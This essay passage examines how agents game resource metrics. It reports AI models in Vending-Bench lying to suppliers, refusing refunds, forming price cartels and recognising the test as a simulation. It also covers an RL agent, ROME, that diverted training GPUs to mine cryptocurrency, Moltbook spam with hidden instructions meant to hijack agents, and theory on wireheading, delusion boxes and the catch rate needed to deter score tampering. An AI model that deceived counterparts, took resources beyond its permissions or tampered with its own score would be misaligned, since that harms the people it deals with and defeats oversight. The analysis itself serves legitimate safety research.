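Faster hardware made grinding a threat, but it explains little of the compression. Halper writes that a DrPlotter format could have come out on Chia's first day if anyone had known how to make one, but developing it took years of research into algorithms. The plots and the rules for rewarding them had barely changed. Farmers had found a new policy, as the cleaning robot did when it discovered the chute.

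### The repair

In *Changes Coming to 3.0* (2026), Chia Network promises that in its new format "One GiB will equal one vote." In the old format, a farmer with compressed plots had to reconstruct data at every challenge, but this took little enough computation to be practical. In the new one, the software must assemble a chain of 16 linked pieces of stored data each time. An honest farmer needs about 60,000 hashes (small standard calculations) to do this. A farmer who has left one bit out of each stored entry gets false matches at every link and needs about 536 million. Leaving out two bits raises the number to 23 trillion.

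The company, which designed the format, estimates that the best attack with a current graphics card would save about 2.5% of the space, or less than 1% after the cost of the hardware. That would reduce the error from fourfold to a few percent, but farmers with money at stake haven't yet had a chance to attack the format. Halper had hoped to see it in use by the end of 2025, and in April 2026 the company was aiming for November. Chia Network's *Timeline*, updated on 2 December 2026, still gave no activation date.

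The fix will also need updating. The company can raise the minimum amount of computing that goes into each plot as processors improve. It doesn't expect to do so for ten years, so until then the fix depends on its forecast about hardware being right.

### Storage that somebody wants

Even a genuine Chia plot contains no useful data. Chia needs plots only as lottery tickets that are hard to fake, but the laboratory wanted room for experimental data. An agent rewarded through proofs of space would fill every drive with plots and lose reward whenever it deleted one to make room for data.

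Filecoin, a storage network that opened in 2020, set out to pay for storage that customers use. Its providers must regularly prove that they still hold a specially encoded copy of particular data. But the proof doesn't show whether anyone wants the data, so a provider with no customers can earn rewards by storing encoded filler. To favour useful data, Filecoin gives approved customer data stored under a "verified deal" ten times the weight of ordinary capacity, such as filler.

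A provider can pose as its own customer, get approval for the filler it already holds, and multiply its weight by ten without storing any more data. Participants in the approval programme have repeatedly disputed allocations because they suspected this. It is hard to tell how common the practice has been, because encrypted filler looks exactly like a customer's encrypted files.

The cheating provider's storage is real, so the gap here is between the total and the goal. Filecoin tried to close it by having people decide which customers were genuine. This brought back the human judgment that a hard number was supposed to replace, and gave providers a reason to deceive the people judging.

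### Programs that competed for memory

In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, programs competed for memory and processor time. Ray filled a simulated computer's memory with copies of a short program that only copied itself. The system divided processor time among the programs, introduced random errors, and removed mainly the oldest programs when memory filled up. It kept no score that a program could forge, and a lineage that failed to occupy memory and get processor time died out.

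Ray's original program was 80 instructions long. Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared that had lost the code for copying. These programs, which Ray called parasites, ran a neighbour's copying code instead, and they reproduced faster because they were shorter. Some hosts became resistant, and other programs later captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves.

Competition for memory and processor time alone produced strategies that nobody had written, which is good evidence for part of the hope behind resource metrics. But many of those strategies worked by exploiting other programs, as the intruder did with other people's disks. Ray wanted to watch evolution, so for him the parasites were a success. Someone who wanted programs that copy themselves efficiently and unaided would have found the memory full of programs that couldn't copy themselves on their own.

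### Followers for sale

Followers are much easier to fake than storage, because accounts are almost free to create. In January 2018 the *New York Times* investigated Devumi, a company that sold followers to actors, athletes, politicians and others. The newspaper estimated that Devumi had at least 3.5 million automated accounts and had supplied more than 200 million Twitter followers, so each account was sold more than 50 times on average. Many of the accounts used real people's names and photographs.

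In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission settled its first case over the sale of fake followers, against Devumi and its owner, with a $2.5 million judgment. A rule it adopted in 2024 prohibits both buying and selling fake followers and views to misrepresent someone's influence for commercial purposes. This makes faking followers and views riskier for a business that can be identified and sued, but does less to deter an anonymous seller abroad or an agent that registers the accounts itself.

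Even a small percentage of fake accounts can inflate many follower counts. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its daily users. Meta's estimates for Facebook in recent years have mostly been between 3% and 5% of monthly users. Facebook has about three billion monthly users, so even 3% is 90 million accounts, and each can follow many others. A particular account's share of fake followers can also differ widely from the platform's average, because the fakes can be concentrated on the accounts of people who paid for them.

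Bought followers make the reading false if the total is the number of people who have chosen to follow. If the total is the number of accounts in the platform's database, the reading is accurate, but accounts are not what an advertiser wants. People paid to press "follow" would pass a test for automation and still be of little use to the advertiser.

### Counting agents on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 27 January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents, with votes, reputation points and followers. Within weeks its home page listed more than 2.8 million agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 distinct agents, about a sixteenth of that number, in posts and comments collected over the site's first 61 days.

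Most of the missing agents may have registered and never posted. Limits on data collection will also have hidden some, so the difference isn't a count of fakes. It does show that the home page number was a poor guide to how many agents were taking part.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) looked for signs of mass registration among 22,020 early agents. It grouped those whose names were the same apart from a number or a common ending, and found 1,448 groups of three or more, containing 6,823 agents (31%). The largest group had 167 members, all with names based on "coalition_node". Of the 18,651 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) that owned the agents, 30.9% had no followers, which suggests that people created many of them to register agents.

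Each of these signs could have an innocent explanation. One of the larger groups had names based on "Gpt", which 125 unconnected people could easily have chosen, and many real people on X have no followers. But hundreds of numbered copies of the same few names are hard to explain without bulk registration.

People could also pose as agents on Moltbook. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reports that the site didn't verify whether an account was an agent, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that early press coverage implied the same. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who got past the site's agent checks to run high-volume spam, including posts with hidden instructions meant to take control of the agents that read them. A count of Moltbook followers, even one that matched the database exactly, would therefore have mixed independent agents, batches of agents under one owner,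 and people.

### Training a model to win an audience

An agent can also raise engagement without fake accounts, by writing what real readers like. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Alexander Pan and colleagues had a language model revise its tweets based on how engaging its earlier ones had been. The tweets became more engaging but also more toxic, although nobody had retrained the model.

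In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) retrained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For the posts, each model wrote competing versions about a news article. Another language model played 20 readers, each with a short biography, and stated which version each reader preferred and why. The simpler of two training methods fine-tuned the model on the version that most readers preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the readers' comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

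El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new articles. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each post with its article and flagged disinformation. They repeated the experiment with a second audience, whose readers they described only by attributes such as age, education and income. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means readers liked the trained model's posts no better than the untrained model's.

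| Model | Simulated audience | Win rate | Change in share of posts with disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Biographies | 57.5% | +189% |
| Llama | Biographies | 52.4% | −29% |
| Qwen | Demographic profiles | 55.7% | +77% |
| Llama | Demographic profiles | 55.8% | −3% |

The first row is the paper's headline result, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The share of false posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. One of the false posts put the death toll of a bombing in Quetta at 80, when the article said at least 78. Llama's posts also became more popular, but fewer of them were false than at the start, when the share was much higher, at 7.78%.

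These results are consistent with the claim that training for popularity does nothing to protect the truth, but they don't support the stronger claim that it always makes a model's posts less truthful. The readers saw the posts but not the articles, so they couldn't reward accuracy. When a false detail made a post more appealing, training reinforced it. Otherwise, the amount of falsehood could drift either way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes would predict a much worse outcome if training continued until it converged, but El and Zou trained for only one pass through the data.

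The results for sales and elections were more consistent. With the first audience, misleading sales claims, populist rhetoric and election disinformation rose for both models under both training methods. With the second audience, election disinformation showed no overall change. The two headline figures for elections come from different models. Llama gained 4.9% in votes, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation came from Qwen, which gained only 2.4% in votes with the training method that produced that rise.

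The audiences were simulated, but the persuasion seems to have worked on real people too. When El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, the readers preferred the trained Llama model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. The total therefore reflected a real preference, but at least in Qwen's case, winning that preference differed from informing people correctly.

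### A firm that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity by how many pull requests per engineer it merged into its code each month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. Given Goodhart's law, one would expect engineers to split their work into tiny changes and report success.

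*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Before the order, active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 they averaged 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. After comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, the researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI, though some of their other methods give lower estimates.

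They looked for the obvious forms of gaming and found little. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share of changes with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points, so engineers weren't splitting their work. Engineers also weren't padding the count with routine maintenance, since new features and bug fixes grew faster than changes overall. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. Output barely changed when the order came. It rose when each developer began using AI and kept rising for months afterwards, which looks more like learning a tool than responding to pressure.

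The company might still have been merging worse code. The most visible sign of that would be a rise in reverts, which undo earlier changes, but the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The count doubled and the work behind it appears to have been real, so this is the best evidence here that people can pursue an output count hard without ruining it as a measure.

However, a revert rate counts a fault only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change instead of patching it. He and colleagues point out that the rate misses outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes grew by a factor of 2.6, more than any other kind of work, but without the company's fault reports the researchers couldn't tell whether engineers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones. They found no sign that AI-written changes needed unusually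 many fixes within two weeks, but they call that evidence only suggestive. The data also don't measure what the new features were worth to customers.

Human review did decline as the number of merged changes rose, and the count didn't reflect this because it includes changes whether or not people have read them. The share of changes that at least one other person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive human review, meaning one with a written comment, fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because total volume grew 3.1 times, the number of changes without human review rose more than these percentages suggest. For every 100 changes the company merged or closed before, about 11 had no human review. It now merges or closes about 310, and about 99 of them have had none, nine times as many.

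The cost of each change rose too. Spending on the main AI tool went from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while output per developer rose only about 1.7 times. The company did not cap this spending, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what an ordinary firm could expect.

Unlike a trained agent, the engineers also had colleagues, reputations and a product they would have to maintain, so the count was never their only reason to act. In Wang and Huang's terms, their alignment gap λ was probably well below 1. An agent that keeps whatever modification raises its number of merged changes would have no other reasons to act unless someone built them in. Automated reviewers would make the count even easier to raise if the agent could learn what they let through.

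Human review is also declining outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. That gap disappears when the analysis weights contributors appropriately, so a few very productive accounts seem to cause it. Among "fleet operators", the contributors who use automation most, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

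## If the total is real, is the metric safe?

Compressed Chia plots and automated Twitter accounts made the measured amounts exceed the real totals, and stricter counting could narrow that gap. It would not exclude the storage that the intruder stole, because that storage was real. Even if the laboratory counted perfectly, so that an agent really held every dollar or processor in its score, the agent could still get more of them in ways that nobody wanted.

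The best evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models. It has had more than sixty models run a simulated vending machine and ranked them by their bank balances.

### A year of running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) presented the original test mainly as a check on whether a model could keep a simple business running for a long time. It also tested whether models could acquire capital, which an AI would need in many scenarios where it becomes dangerous. Among the early 2025 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot its orders.

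In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to run a vending machine. It looks for suppliers, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the model that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. The simulator keeps the account, so the reading always equals the total.

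By mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest average balance, $16,484, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The $969 difference is smaller than the ±$1,074 that Andon Labs gives for Astra's score.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) examines the emails, notes and written reasoning of three models. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose.

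In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. The model told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price, which cut the cost of a can by 26%. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and falsely presented the results as a former distributor's price list.

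Refusing refunds is even simpler. A refund takes money out of the account, and Andon Labs's examples of what affects sales (weekday, season, weather and price) don't include how the shop treated earlier customers.

Price-fixing requires rivals, so it appears only in simulations such as Vending-Bench Arena, where several models run vending machines at the same location. Inc. quotes an email in which Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to join an agreed price of $2.50 for soda, chips and candy and $3.00 for water. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Opus 4.6 also steered competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 contest, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to accept a minimum price and immediately undercut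 them, and that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements. Breaking a price-fixing agreement is dishonest towards the other sellers, though customers pay less.

*Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes arena instructions that put extra pressure on the models by threatening less profitable agents with shutdown.

### Did the misconduct pay?

The table compares average balances from solo runs with the conduct that Andon Labs reported in solo runs and in the arena.

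| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
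| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

The model that earned most in this group never lied, so a high balance doesn't require dishonesty. But the models also differ in skill, so the table can't show how much any of them gained or lost by lying. For example, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception seen in other recent Claude models and scored much lower. Opus 4.8 also fell for scam suppliers, which is a failure of competence, so its lower score can't be attributed to honesty alone. The soda email is better evidence because we can compare the same model's costs before and after a lie.

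Press coverage has sometimes confused solo runs with competitive ones. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* links Opus 5's $11,182 to a year of competition in which it broke agreements with rivals. Andon Labs lists that figure for solo runs, so price-fixing with rivals can't have produced it.

This conduct harms suppliers and customers, but not an owner who wants only money. If the owner also wants to deal honestly and obey the law, it is a way of gaming the metric.

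Andon Labs instructs the models and records what they do, which is much weaker pressure than training. A self-improving agent would keep any behavior that raised its balance, including inventing a soda price.

The suppliers and customers were simulated, and some models identified them as such. According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper about the test, including that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods, and finished twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution. An earlier version, Fable 5, also identified its environment as a simulation. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of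 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

A model that knows it is in a simulation may lie freely to suppliers it believes don't exist, or it may behave unusually well because it expects an examiner to read its emails.

### Shops with real customers

Real shops have been far less profitable. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. Anthropic described it as close to success but prone to curious failures. In Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies made no meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. Another Claude agent, running a kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal*, went broke after buying items that included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

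Andon Labs tried again with current models in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses, with $1,000 of real money per business. The rules required easy refunds and banned unsolicited sales messages (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours, and all 15 lost money.

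| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Every dollar in these accounts was real, but the model that sold nothing still ranked above the one that found nearly all the customers. A model that had spent nothing would presumably have beaten both. A business pays for its advertisements at once, while the customers they attract may return for years, so a 77-hour contest favours the models that advertise least. The accounts accurately recorded three days' profit, which is a poor measure of whether a model can build a business.

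The reported misconduct was milder than in the simulations. Gemini twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have, while Fable refused to enter a false date. This is weak evidence that real customers make models more honest, because the businesses made only twelve sales between them, so there were few customers the models could have mistreated.

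### Processors that mined cryptocurrency

An agent in training already has computing power within reach. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers at Alibaba, describes the training of an agent called ROME. ROME practised tasks by running code in sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside.

During training, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's servers. The researchers first suspected an ordinary security breach. When they compared the alerts with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted graphics processors set aside for training and used them to mine cryptocurrency.

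Mining turns processor time into coins that someone can sell. It harmed Alibaba by taking capacity away from training, raising operating costs and exposing the company to legal trouble. Mining was neither part of the tasks nor needed to complete them. The researchers describe it as a side effect of reinforcement learning, and they did not intend any reward to encourage it.

The cause is less clear. The agent may have sought resources to help with its tasks, but cryptocurrency wouldn't obviously help it finish a programming task. It may also have reproduced behavior described in its training text, since hijacking servers to mine cryptocurrency is a well-known crime. Training could then have strengthened the habit by accident, because reinforcement learning often rewards every action in a successful attempt, including irrelevant ones.

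The incident is therefore weak evidence that trained agents seek resources for a purpose, but better evidence that an agent can use its developer's hardware to make money when nobody has rewarded it for doing so. If the team had scored ROME on coins held, each processor it diverted would have raised its score, and an auditor would have found every coin genuine.

### Why money suits almost any goal

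Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that agents with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources, because resources help with nearly everything. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) formalized part of this argument.

Suppose an agent has $1,000. It can return the money and shut down, or keep the money and later spend it on drives, processors or sensors. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them and one of the purchases does in the other 18, so keeping the money is the best choice under three quarters of the assignments, although none of them rewards money itself.

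Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the options that follow one action include a matching copy of all the options that follow another. Then, however the rewards are valued, at least half of the ways to rearrange them among the outcomes make the action with more options at least as likely to be optimal. They also define the power of a state s:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over reward functions R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

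Here V*(s) is the most reward an agent can expect to collect from s onwards, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s, and the fraction in front converts the sum into an average reward per step. If each final outcome in the example lasts forever and its reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of one such number, and holding the money has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three.

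An agent with some other goal values money for what it can buy. If the laboratory's experiment needs $400 of equipment, the first $400 matters much more than the next $400. A metric that counts money removes this limit, since the ten-thousandth dollar adds as much to the score as the first. We don't need a theorem to predict that an agent scored this way will seek money, because the metric rewards money directly. The theorem is more useful for agents like ROME, which were rewarded for something else.

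### From perfect agents to trained ones

The theorem counts reward functions without weighting them by how likely designers are to choose them. A laboratory that gave shutdown the highest reward would have picked one of the 6 assignments under which the agent returns the money. An impatient agent may also settle for whatever it can do immediately, because if gathering resources takes ten extra steps and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the eventual reward counts for only 35% as much.

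Keeping options open is also not quite the same as gathering resources. A warehouse full of drives is a resource, but it may leave its owner with fewer options than cash would. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they would tend to favour choices that leave more choices for later, but found no general tendency to acquire resources.

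A more serious objection is that the theorem describes optimal policies, which training rarely produces. Training strengthens behaviour the agent has already tried, so it can't reinforce a high-reward strategy that the agent never tries. Turner himself has warned against using the theorem to predict what reinforcement learning will produce.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, that changing a system's settings, such as the reward in training, can redirect it from one outcome to another. If someone can steer the agent with $1,000 equally well towards any of the four outcomes, three of the four targets still involve keeping the money. Nobody knows how closely neural networks meet this condition, since some outcomes are much easier to train towards than others.

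The vending simulations avoid this problem because they use trained models, none of which plays optimally. Several still lied and colluded, but a prompt had told them to maximise the balance, so their behaviour may be weak evidence of what they pursue without that instruction.

### Why firms' pursuit of profit is often useful

Companies also pursue a resource metric, and people have centuries of experience with them. Customers can refuse a bad offer, rivals can undercut a high price, and courts can punish fraud. Under those conditions, a firm's most reliable way to earn more is to make something people want, or to make it more cheaply. In 1970, the economist Milton Friedman argued that a business's social responsibility is to increase its profits, provided that it competes openly, without deception or fraud.

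A simple model of the vending machines shows how much depends on competition. Suppose 100 people pass each day, the most that each would pay for a soda ranges evenly from $0 to $4, and a can costs the sellers $1. The customers' gain is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they did pay.

| | Price | Average cans sold | Sellers' profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $1.50 | 62.5 | $31.25 | $78.13 |
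| Price cartel | $2.50 | 37.5 | $56.25 | $28.13 |

The cartel adds $25 a day to the sellers' accounts and costs their customers $50. The accounts are accurate in both cases.

William Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, made a similar historical argument. He compared societies including ancient Rome, imperial China and medieval Europe, and proposed that the rules determining which activities were profitable varied more than the supply of ambitious people. Ambitious people invented things where invention was profitable, and elsewhere sought favours from the state or waged private war. If Baumol is right, a laboratory can't judge profit as a metric without asking which ways of making a profit are open to the agent.

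### When the agent can influence the restraints

Over a year, the soda cartel earns its members an extra $9,125. If the authorities discover 30% of such cartels and impose a $40,000 fine, the expected fine is $12,000, so sellers that care only about money would stay out. If the sellers can reduce the chance of discovery to 20%, the expected fine falls to $8,000, and the cartel is profitable as long as hiding it costs less than $1,125.

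An agent can also weaken competition. Andon Labs reports that in one simulation, Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into its wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". If the plan had worked, the competitor could no longer have forced Fable 5 to lower its prices.

Large firms also lobby, buy their rivals and hide evidence, yet law and competition have kept many of them useful, partly because firms consist of people. An accountant can refuse to falsify the books, a clerk can go to the police, and a director may fear prison more than a fine. A business run by copies of one model might lack these internal checks, because the copies could all make the same choice. The agents that do best on the metric would also have the most money to spend on influence.

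AI agents are in one respect easier to investigate than human suspects. Andon Labs could tell that the soda price was invented because it had the model's emails and reasoning, which few fraud investigators get from a person. An operator who keeps and reads such records could raise the chance of discovery far above 30%, and could shut down a dishonest agent without waiting for a trial.

These controls are probably enough for an agent that runs a vending machine, but they become less dependable if the agent can hide its reasoning or has enough money to influence its operator and the regulators. The operator could also deduct money from the score for every lie in the records, but that would reintroduce a judge, as Filecoin's approval programme did.

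## Would a self-improving agent tamper with its own score?

The models in Vending-Bench could raise their balances only by trading, because the simulator kept the accounts. But a self-improving agent can rewrite its own code, and it may have access to the counter, the scoring script or the part of itself that defines success. Researchers have argued since the early 2000s about whether a capable agent with that access would tamper with its score.

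### Ten terabytes or a bigger number

Suppose the storage agent holds 1 TB and can either gain 10 TB of working drives or edit the counter to read 1,000 TB.

| | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 10 TB | 11 TB | 11 TB |
| Edit the counter | 1 TB | 1,000 TB |

An agent that values storage compares how much storage each action would produce, so it gets more drives instead of editing the counter. An equally intelligent agent with the same understanding of the edit will still edit the counter if it values the reading.

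The agent that values storage needs no deterrent, because editing the counter doesn't give it more storage. Suppose the laboratory resets a forged reading to zero whenever it catches one. The agent that values the reading will still change it to 1,000 TB unless the chance of getting caught is above 98.9%, because a 1.1% chance of 1,000 TB is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 11 TB. If it can enter a million terabytes, the laboratory has to catch it more than 99.9989% of the time.

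People who expect capable agents to leave their scores alone usually have the first kind of agent in mind, while people who expect tampering are thinking of the second. Much of the dispute is therefore about which kind developers will end up with.

### Why an agent might protect its goal

The most exact argument that a self-improving agent would not tamper with its score comes from the Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite all of its code. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes the program as starting with an ordinary problem solver, a searcher that looks for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the program's hardware, its code, what is known about its environment, and its utility function, a formula for how well things are going. The machine switches to a new program only when the searcher finds a proof that switching now gives higher expected utility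 than keeping the current program, which would go on searching for something better.

The new program may change anything, including the utility function, but the proof has to use the machine's current one. Schmidhuber argues that the machine couldn't adopt a "bogus" utility function that gives huge rewards, because the change would first have to be justified under the old function. If the old function counts working storage, no proof can show that switching to a function that returns 1,000 for everything will bring in more storage.

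This protection depends on proof, and proofs about real software in a complicated world are hard to find. A Gödel machine has to pass up every improvement whose benefit it can't prove. A self-improving agent that tries out changes and keeps the ones that score better avoids this problem but loses the protection, because a test only gives the measured score, which tampering can raise.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro reached a similar conclusion about almost all advanced AI systems, without requiring proofs. An agent that wants to win chess games can predict that it would win fewer if its goal changed, so it has a reason to keep that goal. He also expected such agents to guard against "counterfeit utility", meaning signals of success that don't reflect real success.

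Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function is the number in that register, the robot can increase the number directly and stop playing. Omohundro compares this to rats that pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains and refused food. The term "wireheading", for triggering a reward directly, comes from those rats. If the utility function instead refers to games won in the world, changing the register does not increase the robot's utility.

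He allows a few exceptions. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and advertise it, to deter attackers. It might also delete parts of its utility function that it doesn't expect to need, if they take up a lot of storage. He thinks this is unlikely, but an agent scored on free disk space would have more reason than most to do it.

*AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses Omohundro's thesis, separates the claim that an AI could develop the drives he describes from the claim that it very likely would. It finds strong support for the first and says the second needs more assumptions. That seems right for goal protection. The argument for that drive starts with an agent that already has a clear goal about the world and uses it to plan, and doesn't explain how anyone would build one.

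### Three ways to judge a rewritten self

Even an agent with the right goal may rewrite it, depending on how it evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent that can replace their utility functions at any time.

Suppose the storage agent owns 1 TB and can rent another 10 TB by the day. Its daily utility is the share of a 20 TB target that it holds, so it gets 0.55 with the rental and 0.05 without. Each day counts for 90% as much as the day before, so a constant daily utility of u adds up to 10u. The agent can keep this utility function or replace it with one that always returns 1. After the replacement it would have no reason to rent storage, so we assume it would stop. The table shows how each kind of agent values the two choices, counting from the day after the decision.

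| Agent | How it judges the future | Keep the function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the function it will have on each future day | 5.5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By today's function, assuming its behaviour won't change | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Realistic | By today's function, predicting how its behaviour will change | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in its function, so it may damage its own goal by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave the function alone, because it foresees that a successor with a different function won't rent storage.

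Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version it turns itself into will also act optimally by the original utility function. They call this good performance "nearly tautological", since by definition the agent maximises exactly what they measure. The theorem is still useful because it means designers don't have to punish self-modification, so a realistic agent remains free to make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code.

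Programs can also fail in other ways. Eurisko, a program from the late 1970s that revised its own rules, once assigned the same value to making no errors as to making discoveries, and then did nothing for the rest of the night, according to Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*.

If the laboratory forgot to exclude stolen drives from the utility function, a realistic agent would resist a correction for the same reason that it resists corruption. It might also switch off its own learning if learning was going to change its goal, or stop exploring if exploration lowered its expected utility.

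The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not false inputs, which is the more important limit for the storage agent. Everitt and colleagues point this out in a footnote about a chess agent that might leave its utility function alone and alter the chess program to report wins. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the utility function returns the last reward received. A realistic agent with that function would protect it but still edit the counter.

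The same problem affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected sum of future reward inputs, which are readings. He notes that in some "uninteresting environments" the machine would do best by repeating a single action that stimulates its pleasure centre, and might delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. Goal protection preserves whatever goal an agent has, so an agent whose goal is the reading will keep pursuing it.

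### The delusion box

Training normally gives an agent a reading of a resource rather than the resource itself, because a program can't put a terabyte into a reward signal. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider an agent that can control what it receives. They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, which the agent can program to pass its observations through unchanged or replace them with anything it likes. In the storage example, the box is the file system that the forger altered.

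They consider four idealised agents, which need unlimited computing power. The first is a reinforcement learner, whose reward lies between 0 and 1. It may not be sure that the box exists, so call its probability P and the average reward for honest work r. Using the box yields at least P, because a working box delivers a reward of 1. Not using it yields at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box once

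P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent starts faking its reward when it is about 67% sure of the box, if not earlier. If honest work earns 0.9, the agent needs to be 91% sure, so an agent that already does well has less reason to risk faking its reward.

The second agent seeks a goal whose value halves with each step of delay, and it recognises success only by its observations. Suppose real drives take three steps to arrive and a fake delivery report takes one. The fake report is then worth at least P/2 and the real delivery is worth 1/8, so the agent fakes the report if P is above 25%. A third agent, which earns utility by predicting its observations correctly, programs the box to show something perfectly predictable.

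The fourth agent seeks knowledge, which Ring and Orseau define as ruling out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. If it programs the box to show 1,000 TB, it sees a number it wrote itself and learns nothing about the drives. The box also hides observations the agent could have learned from. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that an ideal knowledge-seeker won't keep using the box. They support this and most of their other conclusions with arguments rather than rigorous proofs.

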